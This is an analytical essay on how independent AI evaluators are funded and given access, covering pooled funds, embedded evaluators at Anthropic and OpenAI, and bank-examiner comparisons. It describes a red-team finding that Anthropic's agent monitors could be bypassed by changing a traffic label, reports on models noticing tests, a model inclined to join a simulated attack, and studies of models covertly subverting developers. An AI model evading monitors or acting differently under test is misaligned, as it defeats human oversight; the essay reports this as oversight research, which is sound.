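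METR's variety of donors offers some protection. Donors such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, are unlikely to react to a report in the same way as someone who has spent years worrying about extinction. But if most of the money came from people with one view of risk, a long list of donors would offer less protection than it appeared to, because many of them might stop giving after the same report. METR's public list leaves out how much each donor gives, so readers can't tell whether most of the money comes from such people.

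Donors probably have more influence over which questions evaluators ask than over the answers. METR concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, so its donors' concerns evidently didn't prevent a reassuring finding. But a donor who wants to prevent loss of control will pay for tests of that danger, and may have no interest in whether a model treats job applicants fairly. An evaluator might report honestly on every question she investigates while nobody funds tests for a whole class of harms.

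Long grants with no conditions on the findings would reduce a donor's influence, as would a limit on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one donor. But philanthropy still wouldn't be a dependable basis for the whole field. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic funding unpredictable and insufficient, and a developer has no obligation to give an evaluator access just because someone else is paying.

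### Letting companies pay but not choose

Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested pooled industry funding, or letting companies pay their auditors but not select them. British financial regulation offers a partial precedent. The Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to pay for a review by a "skilled person", and in some cases the regulator, rather than the firm, appoints the reviewer.

A clearinghouse or regulator would have to do the same job for AI. It could keep a list of qualified evaluators, match one to each assignment and send the developer the bill. The developer would pay for the evaluation but would find it harder to reward a lenient evaluator with more work. It could still pay late or dispute the bill, so the clearinghouse would do better to collect the fee before the evaluation begins.

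Kalkar and colleagues propose a fuller separation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), evaluators licensed or designated by a public authority. A law would require developers to pay in advance into a pooled fund. A fund administrator would collect the money, choose the evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator, and another public body would approve its budget and fees.

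Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a test plan. The administrator would reject plans that were technically inadequate or insecure, then compare prices among the rest. It would pay for agreed stages, such as collecting the data and delivering the final report, whatever the result. Evaluators would receive no bonus for finding more faults, because a bonus would encourage false alarms. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, the proposal's version of back-checks, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto them.

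The administrator would match evaluators to assignments by expertise rather than at random. That makes sense when one group knows biology and another knows hacking, but it gives the administrator more discretion than the researchers in Gujarat had. When more than one evaluator is competent to do an assignment, the administrator could limit this discretion by choosing among them at random.

Developers could also challenge an assignment by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The rule is fair, but in a field with so much overlap it could let developers choose their own evaluators. Suppose three evaluators can do a job, two employ people who recently left the developer, and the third employs nobody with inside knowledge. By objecting to the first two, the developer could get the evaluator least likely to find problems. The administrator would need to ask whether recusing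 individual staff would resolve the conflict before rejecting a whole organisation.

Each precedent for this fund covers only part of it. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board collects compulsory fees from companies but uses them to supervise auditors, whom the companies still hire. Drug companies pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products and can't choose another reviewer. But Congress has to renew those fees every five years, and the agency negotiates with the industry before each renewal. A compulsory fund for AI could face similar pressure from the industry whenever its fees came up for renewal.

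### A voluntary fund on the TÜV model

Koivula and Tlaie were inspired by the TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery and killed someone in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The companies that owned the dangerous equipment thus helped create the inspectors, and Koivula and Tlaie hope AI developers will do the same.

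The proposed AI Assessment Fund would select and pay evaluators. Leading developers might contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million for a company spending $19 billion and $50 million for one spending $100 billion. Even the lower figure would pay for several of the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues priced at $1 million or more. But a developer that rents its computers would contribute much less than one that builds its own data centres, even if their models posed the same risks. Basing contributions on spending on computing power, whether rented or owned, would fix this.

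The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring together the fund's founding members and provide its first money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set rules on who qualifies as an evaluator and which methods evaluators may use, and would rotate evaluators after a certain period with one company.

The main attraction of this plan is that it could start without legislation. But a company that disliked the fund's reports could stop contributing, and the others might then ask why they were still paying. Developers could also influence the list of approved methods. If the list favoured tests their models already passed, the fund could choose evaluators fairly and still produce reassuring reports. The TÜV name doesn't guarantee separation either, since European makers of many medical devices choose and pay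 the body that certifies their products, which is often a TÜV company.

### Paying from the defence budget

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, has published a proposal that would keep developers' money out of assessment altogether. A memo in its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes that the US defence department assign classified testing of AI models' hacking abilities to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so a developer can't offer them more business in return for a better result.

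The memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The department would assign each job, and a centre would report that a model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The director of the National Security Agency would make the final decision.

Federal money removes the centres' dependence on developers but leaves them dependent on the department, which may want to use the models itself. A centre might hesitate to report a danger if doing so would delay a system the department wanted, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because the tests are classified. Developers would also take part voluntarily, so one that received a harsh assessment could decline to submit its next model.

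### Could insurers pay?

An insurer has an unusually good reason to want an accurate evaluation, because it pays if the evaluator misses a fault that leads to a claim. It could choose the evaluator, pay them from the premiums and charge less for systems that did well. Koivula and Tlaie see lower premiums as an incentive for developers to accept thorough assessments, but think this will work only if the law makes developers liable for the harm they cause.

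The insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy's limit. Suppose a policy covers up to $500 million and an evaluation would reduce the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 1 percentage point. The evaluation saves the insurer $5 million on average and saves society $500 million, so the insurer may refuse to pay for a thorough one that costs $10 million. The insurer also can't lose more than it has, and the disasters that worry AI evaluators most could bankrupt it by affecting many policyholders at once.

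Developers could also shop for insurers, much as banks shopped for ratings. An insurer that demanded deep access might lose business to one that accepted a questionnaire, and a very rich developer might do without insurance. But unlike a rating agency, an insurer that is too lenient eventually pays the claims, which limits how far insurers can compete on leniency. This check is much stronger for common, moderate harms than for a catastrophe that has never happened.

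The proposals place control of the money in different hands:

| Proposal | Who collects | Who assigns | Who can cut off the money | Where capture could recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse, from each developer | Clearinghouse | Developers, unless payment is compulsory | The list of qualified evaluators |
| Compulsory pool (Kalkar and colleagues) | Fund administrator | Fund administrator | Lawmakers, or the body approving the budget | Fee renewals, appointments and objections to evaluators |
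| Voluntary pool (Koivula and Tlaie) | Industry-backed fund | The fund | Contributing developers | Membership and approved methods |
| Federal research centres (FAS) | No collection from developers; public money | Defence department | The department or Congress | The department's own interest in using AI |
| Insurance | Insurer, through premiums | Insurer | Developers that change insurers or go without | Competition for customers |

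A pool also creates a new kind of dependence if it becomes the only buyer. An evaluator who offended the administrator could lose all her work at once, rather than the work of one developer among five. Published reasons for each assignment and a right of appeal would help. So would allowing donors to keep funding evaluators outside the pool, because an organisation with other income could criticise the administrator without risking all its funding.

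### Which matters more, choosing or paying?

The incentive condition suggests that who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays. A developer that pays a fixed fee to an evaluator it did not choose and can't dismiss has little way to reward leniency. But if the developer decides whom to invite, it can punish an unfavorable report by not inviting the evaluator back, even if it pays nothing. The Gujarat experiment is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the researchers stopped the plants from choosing their auditors and from paying them at the same time.

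Developers could give up some of this power before any law requires it. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million to cover six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' consent. Anthropic could fund outside evaluation through a similar trust and let the trustees choose the evaluators. The company would then at least be unable to withdraw the money after a bad report.

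Meta still has to top up the trust, and the board can't continue unless it does. If a similar trust held five years of evaluators' fees, evaluators who wrote a harsh report in the first year would still have at least four years of funding left, but a harsh report in the fifth year might affect the next payment. A developer could reduce this pressure by adding a year's fees every year, so that the evaluators always had several years of funding left.

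## Can evaluators work inside a company and stay independent?

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside a developer, usually at a desk in its offices and on one of its laptops. AI developers first tried this arrangement in 2026. An evaluator is more likely to discover a fault inside the developer than through an API. But she spends her days among the people whose work she is judging and follows their employer's security rules, which may make her less likely to report what she discovers.

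### What an evaluator can find only from inside

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls this the first embedded assessment of an advanced AI developer's internal systems. The evaluator found that the monitors checked only traffic that Anthropic's software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, so the monitors did not check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug left calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts) unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

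An outsider could have tested Claude through an API for months without finding either fault, because both were in Anthropic's systems, not in the model.

Some evidence about the models also stays inside the company. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent. A model may later learn to stop mentioning this, so an evaluator who sees only the released version could miss the change. Developers can also miss problems in their own models. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a version of Claude called Hacker-Opus, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

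Evaluators who work inside a company also learn things that nobody planned to tell them. An engineer may mention over lunch a worry he has never raised with his managers. Such remarks help the evaluator but worry the developer's lawyers. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach, so a developer has reason to fear that an evaluator's notes could end up in court. The evaluator might also take what she has learned to a rival. As long as embedding is voluntary, a company can avoid all of these risks by refusing it.

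### The promises of September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. They would have desks, company laptops, ongoing access and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

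Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company. OpenAI soon added that the evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no comparable commitment.

These were public promises by chief executives, and the evaluators still had to negotiate contracts. Amodei's exception for commercially sensitive information was potentially very wide, because almost everything about how a leading developer trains its models is commercially sensitive.

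### What the evaluators asked for

Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people had signed it, and by mid-October the number had passed 200. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, were among them. So were the heads of Transluce, Vals AI and AVERI and employees of METR and SecureBio, whose organisations would gain from better access. All of them signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions:

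- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. The developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their findings and evidence. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
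- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Protection should cover lawsuits, and funding should continue even after a harsh report.
- Evaluators should have the access of the developer's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions should be for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

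The letter does not specify how long evaluators should stay or what happens if a developer ignores them. The more detailed *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, sets out seven choices: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the work, what they publish, and to whom they take serious concerns.

The paper warns that a developer that can choose when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results. Regular visits reduce this problem but give the company time to prepare. Nuclear and food inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced, but an AI developer might need notice to arrange vetting and secure access.

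The paper therefore recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Internal models and safeguards change so quickly that a finding from March may be out of date by June. Colleagues who aren't embedded should periodically review the evaluators' findings, in case the evaluators have grown too close to the company. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The paper also proposes that evaluators eventually take the worst cases to a government body if those routes fail.

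METR published its own proposals on 14 October. Reuters reported that it wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. For studies of unreleased models, METR wanted employee-like access, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms the next day, 15 October. It is developing three tiers of access, with SecureBio in the lowest and a team of six from METR in the highest. Anthropic had first named an embedded evaluator in September. This was Faculty, Accenture's AI business, but the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

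On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In the table, "unclear" means that the announcements and news reports do not settle the point.

| Evaluator | Scope | Systems seen | Contact with staff | Redaction | Right to publish | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Limited | Unclear | Part of Anthropic's approval | Only with approval | One review; wider access possible afterwards |
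| Anthropic's middle tier (no evaluator named) | Unclear | More than the lowest tier | Unclear | Yes, but open to public challenge | Without approval | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic (highest tier) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly what internal risk teams see, with some exceptions | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow categories, open to public challenge | Without approval | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge |
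| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and behaviour | Undecided when announced | Undecided when announced | Undecided when announced | Undecided when announced | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Approved staff; others on request | Confidential information, including evidence | Two reports, with a special rule for what staff say | Four months |
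| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | Findings as the work progresses | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a test of monitoring | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | Confidential information | After redaction | Unclear |
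| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of behaviour late in training | Approved models and safety documents | Approved researchers | Confidential information | After redaction | Unclear |

Apollo has the most clearly defined assignment. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Thezvi quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

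Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If it couldn't find the records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not report the engineer's claim. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since engineers can be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over information that an evaluator can hear only inside the company.

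### How the terms compare with the conditions

METR's unpaid arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what the letter asks for. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. But METR's access is narrower than the letter asks for. Anthropic withholds customer data, which the letter allows, but it also withholds legally privileged material and details of model architecture, which the letter doesn't allow. Architecture can matter for safety because, for example, an evaluator would need to know something about a model's design to work out how much it can reason without writing its reasoning down.

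Reports differ on how this exception works. Reuters says METR cannot access the three kinds of information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic may redact them. METR can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions only if it has seen the redacted material.

SecureBio does not have the editorial control that the letter calls for, because Anthropic must approve what it publishes. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves this right with new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides establish a relationship. That reason applies less to SecureBio, which had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. A stronger reason is that a review of biological risks might contain details that would help someone make a weapon, but a right to redact only those details would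 be enough. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the current review.

Faculty would fail the letter's test because Accenture has a large joint business with Anthropic. Anthropic's own announcement says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty might pass that test, because Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic. The two tests differ on whether an evaluator may have a lot to lose if it could survive the loss.

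OpenAI did well to choose four organisations, since the letter calls for several. But all four are studying alignment and safeguards, and this first phase doesn't include a specialist in biological risk. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. By the letter's standard, none of these is an acceptable reason to deny access.

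Goodfire's position is the hardest to reconcile with the letter, because the company could end up judging its own work. Thezvi says the assignment looks like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values staying separate from OpenAI, but its owners have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if they think it might make another offer.

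METR's terms at OpenAI are weaker than its terms at Anthropic. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run and with whatever access it and OpenAI agree on. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that these terms were "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. Transluce also accepted narrow terms, although it chairs the forum that published the letter and its chief executive signed it. Both may have decided that limited access was better than none, but developers now know that evaluators will accept less than their stated minimum.

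None of the reported terms gives evaluators direct access to the board or protects them from retaliatory lawsuits. METR's own money protects it better than a contract might, but a small group without such reserves would have more to fear from a dispute.

### Who controls the report?

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic had changed its position in its talks with some evaluators.

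The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An employee in the room would make a candid private interview impossible. A ban on working at two developers at once seems more reasonable for individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. In a field this small, it would also stop the few people able to compare the companies from doing so.

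Both companies disputed the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It also said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

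OpenAI's reply doesn't fully rule out the sources' version. A company that can redact any confidential information doesn't need to approve the full text to control what is published, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but most consultants, unlike these evaluators, don't tell the public whether a product is safe.

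### Is it "employee-like access"?

Critics compared OpenAI's November terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes her on why she wants more contact with staff: "They help you find your blind spots." If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee.

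OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list, and could ask OpenAI for a statement about anything they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims under assessment.

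OpenAI has a fair point about Slack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for giving evaluators access to internal messaging but acknowledges that channels mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated plans. The paper also warns that staff may move sensitive discussions elsewhere once they know evaluators are reading. The approved list is harder to defend. An employee with a serious worry may not want the company to know that he has talked to an evaluator, but under these terms he can't have a substantive conversation without its knowledge.

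OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. NPR reports no explanation from OpenAI for the dismissals, and Korbak's role alone doesn't show that he was dismissed for his contact with evaluators. His former colleagues might still understandably wonder whether he was, and be more careful about what they told the next evaluator.

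The open letter protects evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who talk to them, and an employee has more to lose from one frank conversation than an evaluator does. A developer could keep every promise it made to Apollo and still use the approved list to work out which employees might have made a particular comment.

Thezvi argues that OpenAI deserves credit for choosing good evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but that the terms do not keep Altman's promise. On the terms as reported, the credit seems deserved and the promise seems unkept, since employees don't usually need permission to talk to each other.

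### What readers got from METR's November report

The best evidence so far of what the public gains from deep access comes from a study that began before the September promises. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and read internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

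METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

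METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which employees said that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. People answer such polls quickly, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

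The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also said the overall factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but it left out doubt that only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out.

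Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion, although it was awkward for a company that was preparing to go public and whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included the analysis of what might prevent further acceleration. Readers learned that METR had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and that it wasn't confident about this, but they couldn't see why.

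Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would give rivals a plan for doing the same, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

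This is a serious argument, and a convenient one for Anthropic. Readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a rival, because they would need to see it to judge. METR was able to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also conceded that the report relied on the public trusting its judgement more than METR would have liked.

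The open letter's conditions might not have changed much, because they allow redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property and public safety, and Anthropic cited both. Forbidding the removal of unfavourable findings would not be enough either, because Anthropic left the finding in and took out the support for it. Where the evidence about a danger is also a trade secret, the most useful safeguard may be to have another evaluator, or a government body that can keep secrets, read the unredacted version and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

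Such a reader might have had plenty to discuss. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. When METR included other developers' models in its benchmark analysis, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's safety policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

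### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared METR's team to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and nuclear regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. The comparison is useful partly because bank examiners have a long record, some of it discouraging.

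In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why its supervisors had done so little to prevent the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and found that examiners deferred too much to the banks. Inside the Fed, people were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One person told him that they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who were willing to be disruptive and judging staff partly on whether they spoke up.

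The problem persisted after his report. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom the New York Fed had assigned to Goldman Sachs, concluded in 2012 that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change the finding, and the Fed fired her after seven months. It denied that her finding was the reason, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. Segarra had secretly recorded many hours of meetings. In extracts that journalists published in 2014, colleagues worried about how hard they should push Goldman.

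Beim's interviews and Segarra's recordings can't show how common such deference is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) provides broader evidence. US law makes federal and state supervisors take turns examining some banks, so the study could compare how they rated the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the study found no support for the claim that hopes of a job in banking made them lenient. This suggests that an examiner's own institution can make her lenient even when nobody at the bank has offered her anything, though the study doesn't isolate the effect of working in a bank's offices.

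Much of this probably applies to AI. An evaluator who works beside a developer's staff for months depends on them for explanations and will come to like some of them. METR's admission that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders resembles the caution that Beim found. Evaluators could also use his remedy by having a colleague who has never visited the developer argue against each draft, and by recording who disagreed with the final version.

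Bank examiners also work in much larger teams. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison with banks works against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice, whereas six people with an employee's access could spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so he has an interest in more testing, but METR's six people do have to cover the work of a company with thousands of employees.

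The arrangements also differ in who controls the relationship. A bank can't choose its individual examiners, end their visit or restrict them to an approved list of staff. Regulators can replace an examiner without the bank's agreement. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and Apollo will leave OpenAI after four months unless OpenAI wants it to stay.

Unlike METR, bank examiners can't normally publish what they find. Regulators keep examination reports and ratings confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors. But examiners have other ways to make a bank act on their reports. An embedded AI evaluator has few ways to put pressure on a developer apart from publishing, so each redaction reduces her influence more than it would reduce an examiner's.

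US bank examiners may inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. Apollo has no such powers over OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm what an engineer told Apollo, Apollo can only say so in its report. But legal powers don't guarantee that supervisors will act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed.

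## Can governments evaluate AI systems themselves or license those who do?

A government could give AI evaluators legal powers, as it does bank examiners. It could employ the evaluators itself or license private organisations to do the work. Either approach reduces developers' influence over their evaluators but gives officials and politicians influence over them.

### Access by agreement or by law

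UK AISI is part of a government department but has no legal power to examine a model. It relies on developers' promises, such as the one leading companies made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test new models before release. Under such promises, the company still decides when to give access. TIME reported in 2025 that Google had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public.

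CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements, and its position is less secure. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, formed it in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute, which opened under President Biden. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a draft federal law would write the centre into statute. Until Congress passes such a law, a later secretary could redirect it again. But CAISI doesn't need anyone's consent to test models whose weights are public, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it evaluated in a report published in September 2025.

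The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or when the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

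Fines can discourage a developer from refusing access, but they can't make its staff helpful. The investigators at OpenAI learned what some of their evidence meant by talking to researchers who wanted them to understand it. An official who compels access may get the model and the documents, but her questions may get carefully worded answers from lawyers. Voluntary access probably produces better conversations while it lasts, and a legal power matters most when the developer has stopped cooperating.

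### How independent are government evaluators?

Government institutes recruit from the same small group of researchers as developers and other evaluators. UK AISI's senior researchers have included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had headed the centre where METR began, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. VentureBeat reported that some staff at its parent agency opposed his appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

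Public employees do face stricter rules about some of these ties. A US official generally commits a crime if she takes part in a matter that affects the finances of a company with which she is negotiating a job, whereas the METR evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic only had to disclose it. British civil servants may need approval for an outside job for up to two years after they leave government. These rules cover money and careers, but a former OpenAI researcher at UK AISI will still have her old friends and her old ideas about which risks matter.

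A developer also has more to lose by refusing access to a government than to a nonprofit. The government buys the developer's products, decides whether it can build data centres and could require access by law. But governments also want things from developers. In July 2025 the UK signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centres as well as more research with UK AISI. Ministers who hope for that investment have a reason to prefer that UK AISI doesn't embarrass OpenAI, a conflict much like Accenture's at Anthropic.

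Politicians can also change what an institute looks for. When the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Lutnick's instructions for CAISI included guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The centre therefore both tests American models and defends the companies that make them, which an accountant would recognise as an advocacy threat. In its DeepSeek report, the centre found the Chinese models less capable and less secure than American ones. That may well be right, and anyone can rerun the tests on the same public weights, but outsiders can't check a reassuring finding about an unreleased American model that way.

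Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to a separate agency. The Commerce Department still combines the two roles, and the European Commission both enforces the AI Act and promotes European AI.

### Which evaluations should a public body do?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used lessons from auditing in nine other regimes to divide AI evaluation between public bodies and private firms. They based the division on how much harm a failure could do, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a developer's claims. All three are high for the most safety-critical tests of advanced models, particularly those that need grey-box or white-box access, so they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in these tests.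 Private firms could do black-box tests and audits of governance and security more efficiently, under public oversight.

The sensitivity of information matters when testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. To judge whether the model's advice would work, an evaluator may need to know which methods have worked before, and a government can give its own cleared staff classified information that it would never give a start-up. Auditing whether a company followed its own release procedure doesn't require classified information, and accounting firms have long done similar work.

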